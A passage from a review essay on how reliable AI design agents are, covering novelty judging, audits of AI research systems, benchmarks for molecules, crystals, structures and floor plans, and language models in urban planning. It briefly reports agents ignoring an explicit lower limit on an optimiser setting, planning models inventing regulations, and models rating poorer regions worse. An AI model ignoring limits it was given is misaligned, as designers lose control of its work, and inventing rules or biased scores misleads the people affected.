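Models also struggle to judge novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified a single idea at the lowest of five novelty levels, because the models looked for something new in every idea. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that giving a model judge related papers can make its judgments worse. Some judges correctly rejected an idea as not novel from memory, but called it novel after receiving five papers because none of them fully covered it. Some judges did worse than chance when a language model had written the less novel ideas,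 which matters for design agents because all their ideas come from a language model.

Models that judge analogies have a similar weakness. In Shen and colleagues' study, a model agreed with people 88.6% of the time about which of two analogies linked more distant fields, but only 60% of the time about which had the deeper structure. Distance is easier to judge, though it has little to do with whether an analogy is true.

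#### Do high scores predict good results?

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas about language technology by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher chose a topic, received a randomly selected idea on it written by either an expert or an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent about 100 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

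| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the experts' ideas before they were carried out. Afterwards they scored lower, but with 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. For most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards. These were human scores, so even experts had trouble predicting which ideas would work.

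Implementation is also an imperfect test. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that it is costly and that its results reflect both the quality of the idea and the skill of whoever carries it out. Si and colleagues reduced the second problem by assigning ideas at random and forbidding changes to the core method. One team building one borrowed design can't tell how much of the result is due to the idea and how much to its own skill.

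### What audits of AI research systems have found

Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on published work, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation.

A transferred idea is much more like an interpretation than a calculation, so the lowest figure, the one for interpretations, is the most relevant, though also the least precise. The percentages are consistent with 11 correct statements out of 19, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Nusrat and Nusrat's later audit also had mixed results, with one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one failure, but it covered only three hypotheses and reused the data that Kosmos had analysed.

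Outsiders often can't do such audits. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) examined what 24 AI research systems make available for checking. Of these systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public versions of the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that their results were new.

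Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, feeding results into new experiments without human involvement. In seven of those, the loop only reran the work mechanically, and in another, only the developers vouched for the check. Only CAMEO, a materials-discovery system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check in its loop.

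The survey mostly covers computational research, and its two coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about released files, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Ding and colleagues also rank kinds of checks, with formal proofs at the top, followed by software tests, physical measurements, human judgement and, at the bottom, a model's opinion. A structural calculation for a beam ranks fairly high, but the claim that a city grows like a metal has so far been checked by little more than human judgement and models' opinions.

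Even a physical measurement needs careful interpretation. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how the lab had identified them.

### Do early ideas need validation at all?

Some designers would object that an analogy, such as a metaphor for a library or a sketch based on a shrimp, only has to start a conversation, and that demanding proof too early would lead people to abandon good ideas.

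This is partly right, and Wang and Luan treat their model judge as advisory for this reason. Wrongly accepting an idea wastes one experiment, but an idea the judge wrongly rejects may be lost permanently. If the judge gives no usable answer, the idea goes through, and the system stores every rejected idea with the reasons so that someone can reconsider it.

A transferred idea can come to be treated as fact without any new evidence. An agent might write that a twisted stack "may deflect cracks, as in the mantis shrimp". A second agent summarises this as "a crack-deflecting panel", and a third, which has to reduce weight, makes the panel thinner because it deflects cracks. The claim was easy to accept as inspiration. The third agent relies on it as a property of the material, although nobody decided to accept it as one.

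Labelling early ideas is therefore more important than testing them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) used a prompt that required AI tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, and not to present repeated unsupported claims as facts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends similar distinctions and adds that several papers based on the same data should not count as independent evidence.

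A design agent could label its three claims in the same way, recording for each whether anyone has tested it and how. The agent could still borrow the twist from the shrimp, but the label would warn a later agent not to make the panel thinner until someone has tested enough panels to failure.

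## How reliable are design agents with materials, structures and buildings?

In published tests from 2026, the best design agents succeed in 60% to 99% of tasks with molecules, parts and buildings. These figures can't be compared because the tests define success differently, from placing every atom correctly to pleasing a designer. Researchers have 3D-printed a few of the designs, but every score comes from a calculation or from a person or model evaluating a picture.

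### Building a molecule from a drawing

Chemists draw molecules flat, with solid wedges for bonds that point towards the viewer and hashed wedges for bonds that point away, but a simulation needs a 3D position for every atom. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, gave nine language models 300 drawings and asked for those positions. The models could run code, look at the structures they had built and adjust them with a fast quantum-chemistry program. A separate program then checked that each structure had the right atoms, bonds and handedness, and roughly the right arrangement of groups around any metal atom.

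Each model had one attempt at each of 300 molecules. GPT-6 Astra built 76.0% of them correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol built 71.3% at about a seventh of the cost, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 54.0%, and the weakest model built 25.0%. Only 29 of the molecules were built correctly by every model.

The average success rate fell from 65.0% for molecules of up to 51 atoms to 38.0% for those with more than 107. It was also lower for structures from research papers (41.1%) than for examples chosen to illustrate standard geometries (68.4%). Most of the research structures contain metals and many are large, so the test can't separate the effect of metals from that of size.

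The drawing already specifies the molecule, so none of this is design yet. But an agent that misreads the drawing will simulate the wrong molecule.

### Proposing new crystals

In two studies, agents had to propose crystals that were stable, unique and novel. In both, a crystal counted as stable if breaking down into other known compounds would release no more than 0.10 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A unique crystal differed from the system's other proposals, and a novel one was missing from the reference databases.

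Choi and Jung compared 100 investigator agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra with one agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. Across six sets of elements, the group submitted 220 crystals, 1.9 times as many as the Astra agent. Of the group's crystals, 48 were stable, unique and novel, compared with 29 of the Astra agent's. The group had more qualifying crystals because it submitted more, as the Astra agent's crystals qualified slightly more often (25% against 22%).

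How the investigators worked together mattered more than how many there were. An organised group of 100 averaged 8.00 qualifying crystals per set of elements, and doubling the group to 200 raised the average only to 8.33. When 100 investigators wrote proposals independently and a single agent developed the results, the average was 1.67, lower than the 2.50 for one Terra agent working alone. Luck may have played a part, because each system had only one run per set of elements, and over a third of the 48 crystals from the organised group of 100 came from one set (aluminium, copper and magnesium).

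The group's advantage also depended on the task. The group found 17 lead-free crystals with a suitable band gap, the property that determines which light a semiconductor absorbs, while Astra found eight. But Astra found seven light, stiff materials and the group found two. The 17 crystals have only eight different compositions, and the model that predicted their band gaps takes only composition as input, so the 17 successes rest on eight predictions.

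*Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (Le, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents MatEvolve, a system running on Claude Fable 5 that looks for magnets that use little of the scarce rare-earth elements. It describes a known crystal in words, as a list of recurring patterns such as a cage of 20 iron atoms around a samarium atom. The agent edits the list, gives a reason for each change, and builds a new crystal structure from the edited list.

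In a preliminary test, the system tried to rebuild 948 known crystals from such descriptions alone, and 59% of the results matched the originals. The descriptions leave out all distances and coordinates, so some mismatches were likely.

The main test used density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation, to check 400 crystals from MatEvolve and 400 from each version of MatterGen, a generative model trained on known crystals.

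| Method | Stable, unique and novel | Of these, strongly magnetic | Of these, a new structure type | Both magnetic and a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatEvolve | 115 | 104 | 89 | 80 |
| MatterGen, no target | 112 | 8 | 22 | 2 |
| MatterGen, steered towards magnetism | 94 | 88 | 5 | 5 |

MatEvolve was no better than MatterGen at finding stable new crystals, but it was better at finding magnetic crystals of a new structure type, which it had been instructed to find. MatterGen had no instructions about structure type. It also produced all its candidates at once, while MatEvolve could use the DFT results of earlier rounds.

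The agent's edits seem to account for most of the lead. A separate ranking program selected which of MatEvolve's 800 proposals to check, and 48 of the 400 it passed over also met every criterion when Le and colleagues checked them later. However, the criteria don't cover resistance to demagnetisation, which a permanent magnet needs as well as strong magnetism.

The two studies also use "stable" and "novel" differently. Choi and Jung estimated stability with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation, and compared their crystals with one large database. Le and colleagues used DFT and also checked a second database of about five million structures. Some of Choi and Jung's 48 crystals might not pass Le and colleagues' stricter tests.

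### From a crystal to a recipe

A laboratory also has to be able to make the crystal. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected Claude Opus 5.5 to their group's database of calculated crystals, its property models and a graph of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked the agent for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell and that a laboratory could make. The agent answered this question with each of three sets of tools.

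| Tools | Proposed compound | Advice on making it |
|---|---|---|
| All | Sr₂ZnP₂ | Proportions, heating steps, containers that should not react with it, and impurities to look for |
| All except the reaction graph | KCuZrS₃ | A general method, with temperatures to be taken from a 1992 paper that the agent could not open |
| Web search only | Ba₃Zr₂S₇ | A recipe adapted from one for a related compound |

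The agent's advice clearly became more specific when it had access to more data, but it is harder to tell which data helped, because removing the reaction graph also removed the group's written procedures and its table of facts about compounds. Each answer comes from a single run, and nobody has tried the recipes.

A detailed recipe can still be a bad one. Pires and colleagues ranked possible reactions by the energy they release, and the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists had used. The reactions that release the most energy tend to involve substances that chemists don't handle in air.

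The researchers also asked for a material that would survive air and moisture. The agent recommended Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅, estimated its band gap at 1.0 to 1.6 eV, and asked for a more accurate calculation before any experiment. The researchers ran that calculation and got 0.98 eV, too low for a good solar cell. The agent's backup had a gap of 1.63 eV and was the better candidate. The calculation the agent requested would have kept a laboratory from making the wrong compound.

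### Hitting targets and matching tastes in parts

The results for parts come from older models. *AutoMS* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-agent system on 17 microstructure tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2. A microstructure here is a small cell, repeated throughout a part, whose shape affects how stiff the part is and how well it conducts heat and electricity. Improving one of these properties often worsens another. Language-model agents turn the request into numerical targets and coordinate the work, while a conventional search program adjusts the cell and a simulator tests it.

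A run succeeded if at least one candidate came within 10% of every target in the simulation. AutoMS succeeded in 83.8% of runs, compared with 66.7% for the best conventional optimiser and 69.2% for one agent using the same search program. All of them used the same program to generate shapes. With a single attempt and no feedback, that program solved only 6 of the 17 tasks.

It isn't clear which part of AutoMS accounts for its success. Removing the whole search method lowered the success rate to 78.3%, but removing one component of that method lowered it further, to 66.7%. Zhao and colleagues also describe the errors on two representative tasks as consistently below 3%, but in their results the amount of material is off by 5.9% in one and 4.8% in the other, both within the 10% tolerance.

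The simulator also models the cell as repeating forever, whereas a real part has edges. It averages the stiffness over three directions, so a cell that is stiff in two directions and soft in the third could still meet the target. Zhao and colleagues printed some of the cells, which shows that a printer can make them but not that they perform as calculated.

*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes agents that try to satisfy a designer's taste by controlling a topology optimiser, a program that places a fixed amount of material so that a part is as stiff as possible. The designer wanted a phone stand and a beam with branches like a tree's. After each attempt, one model looked at pictures of the result and changed the optimiser's settings, and a second model scored the new design.

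In 6 of 10 trials for each object, at least one version had the branching the designer wanted. Without access to the pictures or its earlier attempts, the first model succeeded in only 1 of 10 phone-stand trials. The models were small and old even when the study appeared (Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion), so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

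The model that scored the designs was a poor substitute for human raters. On a five-point scale, it matched a human rater's score 32% of the time for the phone stand and 20% of the time for the beam, where its agreement was no better than chance. Pairs of human raters gave the same score at least 40% of the time for both objects.

### Frames, building codes and floor plans

Before engineers can check a building, they have to describe its beams, columns, supports and loads to an analysis program. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* tested whether agents could do this from a written description, using ten frames with ten trials for each. A trial succeeded if the calculated responses at selected points were within 1% of those from a model the researchers had built by hand.

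The system, which used two fairly small open models, succeeded in 90% of trials. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the whole script in one go, never succeeded. The comparison favored the system, because its instructions included a template of the analysis program's commands, while the two larger models had to recall them. The program could import only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's. The larger models also couldn't test their scripts and try again, and both are now several generations old.

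Dividing the work made a large difference here, unlike in Luo and colleagues' beam system. Merging the two agents that write the script reduced accuracy on three of the frames from 80–90% to zero. The frame scripts can exceed a thousand lines, which may be too much for a small model to write at once.

Automatic checks covered errors in the geometry, such as duplicate joints and beams with missing ends. The remaining errors were mainly ones these checks did not cover. Agents gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified.

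The test provides little evidence about load paths, the routes by which weight and wind forces travel down to the ground. Each building is described by a grid that gives the number of storeys in each square. Squares are filled from the ground up, so every column continues straight down to its base. Load paths become difficult when an upper column stands on a beam, or when walls and braces have to resist the wind, and the system can't represent either case.

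Luo and colleagues tested code compliance more directly, and their system scored 98.6%. A score that high is unsurprising, because the system repairs each design in response to its own rule checker. In such a test, a design "meets the code" if it passes the rules someone programmed, but a full building code also covers fire escapes, foundations and other matters.

Even so, a programmed check is safer than a language model's verdict, as Jiang and colleagues found in *Vibe Building*.

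Floor plans have fewer rules that a program can check. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to divide one floor of an apartment building into flats, corridors and cores (the shafts for stairs and lifts). The model doesn't plan or call tools, so it isn't an agent. It learned from millions of synthetic layouts, 10,000 layouts that architects had corrected, and 90,000 comparisons that architects had made between layouts.

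FLOORA received the outlines of real buildings and made five attempts at a layout for each. For 94% of the outlines, at least one attempt passed every geometric and functional check. These checks favoured FLOORA over the much larger general models in the comparison, because its training had rewarded it for passing them. In a more convincing human evaluation, ten people compared layouts for 100 outlines and chose FLOORA's as the best in 89.3% of their evaluations. The general models could not use tools or correct their work, so an agent built on one of them might do better.

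Some of the general models' layouts passed all the checks but had poorly connected corridors. The functional check counts corridors and cores and tests whether enough flats are large enough, so a floor can pass even if residents would struggle to reach the stairs.

### Comparing the standards

A successful design can still lack something that its next user would take for granted.

| Study | What counts as success | Best result | What a successful design may lack |
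|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Right atoms, bonds and handedness, and roughly the right arrangement around metals | 76.0% of molecules | A realistic shape, because the check ignores energy |
| Choi and Jung | Stable according to a surrogate model, unique and novel | 48 crystals from six sets of elements | Confirmation by DFT, and a way to make it |
| Le and colleagues | Stable according to DFT, novel, magnetic and a new type | 80 of 400 crystals | Resistance to demagnetisation, and a way to make it |
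| Zhao and colleagues | One candidate within 10% of every simulated target | 83.8% of runs | Measured performance |
| Stewart and colleagues | One version with the branching the designer wanted | 6 of 10 trials | A minimum stiffness |
| *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* | Within 1% of a hand-built model | 90% of trials | Members strong enough for the loads |
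| Luo and colleagues | No violation of the programmed code rules | 98.6% of designs | Compliance with the rest of the code |
| Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues | One of five layouts passes every check | 94% of outlines | Corridors that work, and a structure |

Some of these scores count the best of several attempts. That is fair when a program can identify the best attempt, as it can with Zhao and colleagues' simulated targets. With Stewart and colleagues' system, a person has to choose because the system's own judge is unreliable.

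The studies also use incompatible tolerances. Zhao and colleagues would accept a material 9% less stiff than requested. A frame made from it would sag about 10% more than one made from the requested material, which is ten times the error that the frame study allowed. Multiplying the percentages these studies report therefore can't give a reliability estimate for a chain from molecule to building, even if errors did not build up from step to step.

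### What a solver catches and what it misses

A solver, such as a finite-element program or a DFT code, is good at exposing designs that can't work within its model. A frame with no supports usually produces an error, because the equations have no unique solution. A simulation also shows immediately when a microstructure conducts too little heat, so the agent can try again.

A solver can't detect that it has been given the wrong problem. Suppose an agent designs the 12-metre beam from Luo and colleagues' system for a load of 25 kilonewtons per metre, and the calculated sag is 47 millimetres, just within the limit of 48. If the brief left out a roof garden, or the client adds one later, the true load might be 35 kilonewtons per metre, and the real beam would sag about 66 millimetres. The calculation would still look right, because the supports in it would carry 300 kilonewtons between them,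 which matches the total load the agent entered.

The frame study found the missing and extra loads only because it had a correct model for comparison. An engineer working on a new building has no such model. If the written description itself contained the wrong load, even a perfect score would not reveal it.

An agent can also use a correct calculation to answer the wrong question. One of Xu and colleagues' drawings showed malayamycin A, a natural product with six atoms whose handedness has to be right. GPT-6.1 Sol's program read the wedges at four of them but missed the two bold bonds that showed the handedness of the other two. It built all four possible versions of the molecule and kept the one with the lowest energy, which was slightly more stable than the molecule in the drawing but was a different molecule. GPT-6 Astra read the drawing correctly.

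An agent's wrong reasoning about settings often has no visible consequence. In one of Stewart and colleagues' phone-stand trials, the agent halved the stiffness of the material to get thinner branches. Halving the stiffness in this type of problem doubles how far the stand bends but does not change the best shape. In another trial, the agent tried to use a function that the system did not have, and did not detect that nothing had happened. The agent also sometimes ignored an explicit lower limit on one setting. The optimiser ran normally in all these cases.

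Feedback corrected some mistakes. One agent kept raising a setting that makes branches thicker, mistakenly treating it as a way to make them thinner. It lowered the setting after its scores fell. But a design that happens to score well can reinforce such a mistake, as the first attempt in that trial did.

Solvers also have errors. Le and colleagues calculated a magnetisation of 1.73 tesla for a new arrangement of samarium, iron and carbon, while a database lists 0.064 tesla for another arrangement of the same atoms. They can't tell whether the arrangement causes the difference or whether the two calculations settled into different magnetic states. The band gap of Sr₂ZnP₂ was calculated for a perfectly ordered crystal, but half of the zinc sites were empty in the only sample chemists have reported.

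A language model can sometimes spot such an error. According to Pires and colleagues' reaction graph, strontium sulfide does not react with water, but it does. The agent disregarded the graph on this point, described its own compound's resistance to moisture as untested, and suggested soaking a sample to find out.

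## What changes when the design is a city plan?

A city plan differs from a building design in more than size, because the people who have to live with it disagree about what it should achieve and change their behaviour in response to it, and it burdens some of them far more than others. An engineer can check a beam against an agreed limit on how far it may sag, but a council has no agreed limit on how much it may lengthen one neighbourhood's journeys to shorten another's.

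Suppose a town of 10,000 people has to choose between two road layouts. Layout A saves 9,000 residents five minutes a day but delays the other 1,000 by 20 minutes. Layout B saves everyone two minutes. Layout A saves more time on average, at 2.5 minutes per resident, but layout B is better for the 1,000 people whom A would delay. A program can calculate these figures, but choosing between the layouts is a political decision. The figures may also be wrong a year after the road opens, because a faster road attracts people who used to take the bus or stay at home.

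In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called planning problems "wicked". *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, that every attempt to solve it is a one-shot operation, and that a solution is better or worse only relative to values that people dispute. Such problems are difficult for design agents, which work best when they can try something, get a score and try again.

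### How planners use language models

Zheng, Xu and colleagues argue for using language models as planning assistants in *Urban planning in the era of large language models*. Planning draws on geography, economics, sociology and ecology, and a language model has some knowledge of all four.

One approach divides the work into three stages. In concept design, a planner describes a site's needs and rules, and a language model suggests, for example, where a business hub might go. A model that handles images then turns the text and a base map into a land-use layout or a street scene. Finally, simulated residents with different ages, jobs and habits go about their day in the planned district, which gives the planner estimates of travel distances and facility use before construction. Human planners revise the results throughout. Real residents could also discuss a plan with a model in ordinary language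 instead of working through the regulations.

Two small tests support the proposal. The largest version of Qwen2, an open model, did better than the top 10% of human planners on exam questions about planning concepts. In communities in New York and Chicago, simulated residents' most-visited places closely matched the hotspots in real mobility data. But those places already existed, and planners usually want to know how people will use something that hasn't been built yet.

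Exam scores are also weak evidence of judgement. Deng and colleagues tested 25 mostly small models on 405 planning scenarios, and report that the models invented regulations and struggled when legitimate aims conflicted. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored 97.5% on recalling facts and 86.1% on analysis, but only 39.5% on evaluation, the level meant to test practical wisdom.

That last score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between the two scores may come partly from the format of the questions. In the published example of an evaluation question, the model must name a theory from its description. In the example for analysis, the model must judge whether a statement is true, which it can get right half the time by guessing. Deng and colleagues also expect the leading commercial models to score higher.

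Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design*. They find generative AI useful for drafting text, producing design images and simple 3D models, and evaluating plans. But it can't yet, they conclude, produce comprehensive planning documents or layouts that comply with regulations by itself, or reliably improve a proposal over repeated rounds.

A newer result makes the last point partly out of date, though only for narrow tasks. *CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of problem based on maps of Chinese cities: assigning uses to parcels of land, choosing new roads, and placing charging stations. When a DeepSeek model could only reason in text, 17% to 28% of its plans met the constraints. This rose to 96% to 100% when the model could run a program that checked and scored each plan, and then revise the plan.

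The researchers also trained a much smaller model for these tasks. It scored best or tied for best in eight of nine comparisons, but it never beat the best conventional search method by more than 0.025, when good plans scored roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Its main advantage is that it handled all three tasks, whereas the search method that did best on roads nearly failed at placing charging stations in the largest areas.

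"Feasible" here means that a plan satisfies the constraints in the program, and the score is fixed in advance for each task. Residents had no say in the constraints or the score. The system handles only the part of planning that remains after someone has resolved disagreements about goals.

#### A deployment in English councils

Planning authorities have started with more clerical work. The British government developed a tool called Extract, which uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning records, some of them handwritten, into digital data and maps. In trials with councils in Hillingdon, Exeter, and Nuneaton and Bedworth, it took about three minutes per record, according to the government's June 2025 announcement. A planning officer typically needs one to two hours.

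That is a large saving on a tedious job, and officers can check the output against the original. But a record of where building restrictions apply affects what people may do with their homes, so a boundary drawn on the wrong side of a garden would matter to its owner. The three-minute figure doesn't show whether councils then made better or faster decisions. Extract doesn't propose plans, so we can learn little from its results about agents that would.

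### Do language models know how cities work?

An agent that proposes city plans needs some idea of how cities behave. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o has this understanding by having it invent data about fictional places and comparing the data with real cities.

The researchers used GPT-4o in four cases. In the first, it invented tables of 100 metropolitan areas with their populations, road lengths and economic output. In the second, it estimated how much land is built over in each one-kilometre ring around a city centre. The third case tested ideas about neighbourhoods from the writer Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that lively streets need density, mixed uses, short blocks and some old buildings. In the fourth, GPT-4o compared photographs of streets and judged, for example, which looked safer.

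For the three numerical cases, the researchers made about 100 requests with each of two prompts. The basic prompt gave only the variables, units and format, while the detailed prompt added realistic ranges and described how places vary.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Real places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent for roads | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 (US) |
| Scaling exponent for economic output | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.13 (US) |
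| Steepness of the fall in built-up land away from the centre | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 (50 cities) |
| Outward steps at which built-up land increases | 0 | 0 | 19 (the same cities) |
| Effect of old buildings on pedestrian activity | −0.05 | −0.08 | +1.19 (Melbourne) |
| Variation in pedestrian activity explained by five features | 98% | 98% | 38% (Melbourne) |

GPT-4o reproduced the general shape of the first three patterns. Roads increased more slowly than population, economic output increased slightly faster, and built-up land thinned out with distance. For roads, individual tables matched the real exponent less closely than the averages did, missing it by about 0.1 on average with either prompt.

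The generated cities lacked much of the variation found in real ones. In a real city, built-up land often increases again farther from the centre, because of a suburb's centre or an industrial estate, but in the typical generated city it never did. A planner who tested a bus network on these cities would be testing it on places with no secondary centres. In a separate set of requests with the basic prompt, the largest city in a table typically had about seven times the population of the smallest. The detailed prompt raised that ratio to about 460, compared with about 7,200 in samples of 100 real Chinese cities.

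Walking was also too predictable in the generated neighbourhoods, where five features of the buildings and blocks almost completely determined how many people walked. In Melbourne, the same features left most of the variation unexplained. The effect of old buildings also had the wrong sign. Short blocks went with more walking in the generated data and less in Melbourne, although that result is uncertain because it rests on only 52 sites, many of them close together. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of those sites by pedestrian activity, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the street photographs, it agreed with a person's choice in 55% of 6,000 comparisons, each with three possible answers.

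#### Did the prompt supply the pattern?

The basic prompt did not state the scaling laws, so GPT-4o did not copy them from it. But the detailed prompt described how a city thins out from its centre, so the declining curves under that prompt are weaker evidence.

Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the names of 50 real cities made little difference to the results, which suggests the patterns did not depend on remembered facts about those cities. When the prompt contained a rule that contradicted the usual scaling law, the output followed the rule. When the researchers asked for one row at a time instead of a whole table, the pattern often did not hold. In 12 examples, whole tables gave average exponents of 0.92 for roads and 1.23 for economic output, while separate requests gave 3.01 and 2.43. An exponent of 3.01 for roads would mean that a city with twice the population had about eight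 times the roads.

A likely explanation is that the model keeps a table consistent while writing it, but has a much less stable idea of how many roads a city should have. The researchers can't rule out that it also draws on memorised examples.

For planners, the more serious problem is probably that the model follows contradictory rules. If a planner's prompt assumes that wider roads revive a high street, the generated data may well show that they do, so the planner can use the data to illustrate the assumption but not to test it.

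The model also seems to assume that a single city grows according to the pattern found by comparing different cities. When the researchers raised the population in a fictional city's description and changed nothing else, roads grew with an exponent of 0.68, whereas Marquis and Barthelemy found that the built-up area of individual cities grew roughly in proportion to population. This comparison is only rough because roads and built-up area are different quantities.

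GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may lose less of the variation. In one check with GPT-5.6, the curves of built-up land were more detailed and closer to those of real cities.

### Which places do models know?

Zheng and colleagues warn that models may also give poorer results for less typical towns, because large cities produce far more data than small ones.

Models can also be biased against places. In 2024, Rohin Manvi and colleagues had language models rate locations around the world. The models gave poorer regions, including most of Africa, lower ratings on subjective qualities such as the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of residents. An agent that ranked districts for investment could include a similar bias in a score with a neutral name such as "development potential". Structural calculations don't have this problem, because how far a beam sags doesn't depend on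 the wealth of the district.

### Simulated residents and real ones

In several research systems, simulated residents comment on a plan while a planner agent revises it. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes such work as a way to capture the different values in a real community. Whether it does depends on how closely the simulated residents resemble real ones.

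*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open models with 843 Americans who had taken part in a survey experiment on affordable housing. Each person rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a proposed development two miles from home and another an eighth of a mile away. Support was 0.465 points lower for the nearby development, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. The researchers gave each model a political affiliation and a housing status and asked it the same questions.

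Only Qwen 2.5 14B came close to matching the difference between human owners and renters, and its average was good because its errors cancelled out. Another model got the direction of that difference wrong.

| Group | Extra drop in support among owners, people | Extra drop in support among owners, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
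| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 |

A council that relied on Qwen would wrongly conclude that Republican owners and renters felt much the same about a nearby development. It would also greatly underestimate disagreement within each group, because Qwen's answers typically had about a tenth of the variance of people's. Asking about the nearby site first changed the difference between owners and renters in Qwen's answers by 0.367 points, more than the whole effect. The researchers detected no such shift in people's answers.

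In one experiment, Mistral 7B gave complete answers in only 171 of 720 sessions. It answered all four versions of the questionnaire for only 29 of 180 matched profiles, all of them Democrats. An analyst who discarded the incomplete answers, as analysts often do, would have removed every simulated Republican and independent from the comparison.

These models are small and well behind the best available, and the profiles contained little more than party and housing status. A stronger model with richer profiles might do better, but a planning team would have to survey the real residents to find out, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

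Simulated pedestrians need the same comparison. In *TravelAgent* (Noyman and Larson, 2024), agents explored 3D models of buildings and streets from eye level and completed 76% of their tasks across 100 simulations. A failed search for an exit might mean that the layout is confusing or that the agent misread a picture, and we can't tell which from the completion rate alone.

A more promising use of agents is to help real people take part. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) notes that companies already sell "synthetic audiences", although nobody has shown that these reproduce the range of real preferences. It suggests using simulated audiences only to anticipate questions, such as those about cost and timing. The study itself used agents to consult people, but these were paid online workers discussing a fictional city. Their comments differed sharply from those that Lausanne residents had posted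 about the real project behind the study. People who would live next to a project seem to think about it differently, which is a good reason to consult them even where the law doesn't require it.

### Alexander's overlapping city

Planners borrowed ideas from other fields long before they had language models. In his 1965 essay "A City is Not a Tree", the architect Christopher Alexander used set theory to criticise one of the most common, the hierarchy.

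In a tree, any two groups are either completely separate or nested one inside the other. A planner who thinks this way divides a city into districts, each district into neighbourhoods with their own schools and shops, and each neighbourhood into blocks. Alexander argued that many planned cities, including Brasília and Chandigarh, have this structure, but that groups overlap in cities that grew over centuries. He pointed to Middlesbrough in England, where the areas served by schools, clubs and shops did not coincide with one another or with the neighbourhoods a planner had drawn.

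He called the overlapping structure a semilattice. In it, two groups can share elements, and the shared elements also count as a group. His example was a street corner in Berkeley, where people waiting for the traffic light read the newspapers on display outside a drugstore. The light belongs to the traffic system and the newspapers to the shop, but the pavement where people stand belongs to both. With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 groups of two or more, while a semilattice can contain more than a million.

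Design agents usually divide a problem into separate parts. This works well for a frame, where one agent can place the beams and another the loads, but in a city the overlap between parts may be the most valuable. CityPlanner, for example, handles land use, roads and charging stations as separate problems on separate pieces of the map. A school that serves children from two pieces, beside a road widened in a different task, would not fit neatly into any one piece or problem.

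Alexander warned that overlap by itself can also produce chaos, and he could not yet say exactly which overlaps a city needs. An agent told to maximise overlap would therefore make the same kind of mistake as one told to build a tree.

### Forrester's declining city

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for simulating how orders, inventories and jobs rise and fall in industrial companies. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), he applied it to a city, with advice from John Collins, a former mayor of Boston.

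His model city has a fixed area of land, three types of business, three types of housing and three groups of people: managers and professionals, skilled workers, and the "underemployed". People move in when the city is more attractive than the limitless outside world around it, and leave when it is less attractive. Over a simulated 250 years, the city grows, fills its land and then stagnates with ageing buildings and too few jobs.

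Forrester then tested policies in the model, where building cheap housing made matters worse. It attracted more underemployed people and took up land that businesses could have used, so there were fewer jobs for more people. He recommended demolishing about 5% of slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses on the land.

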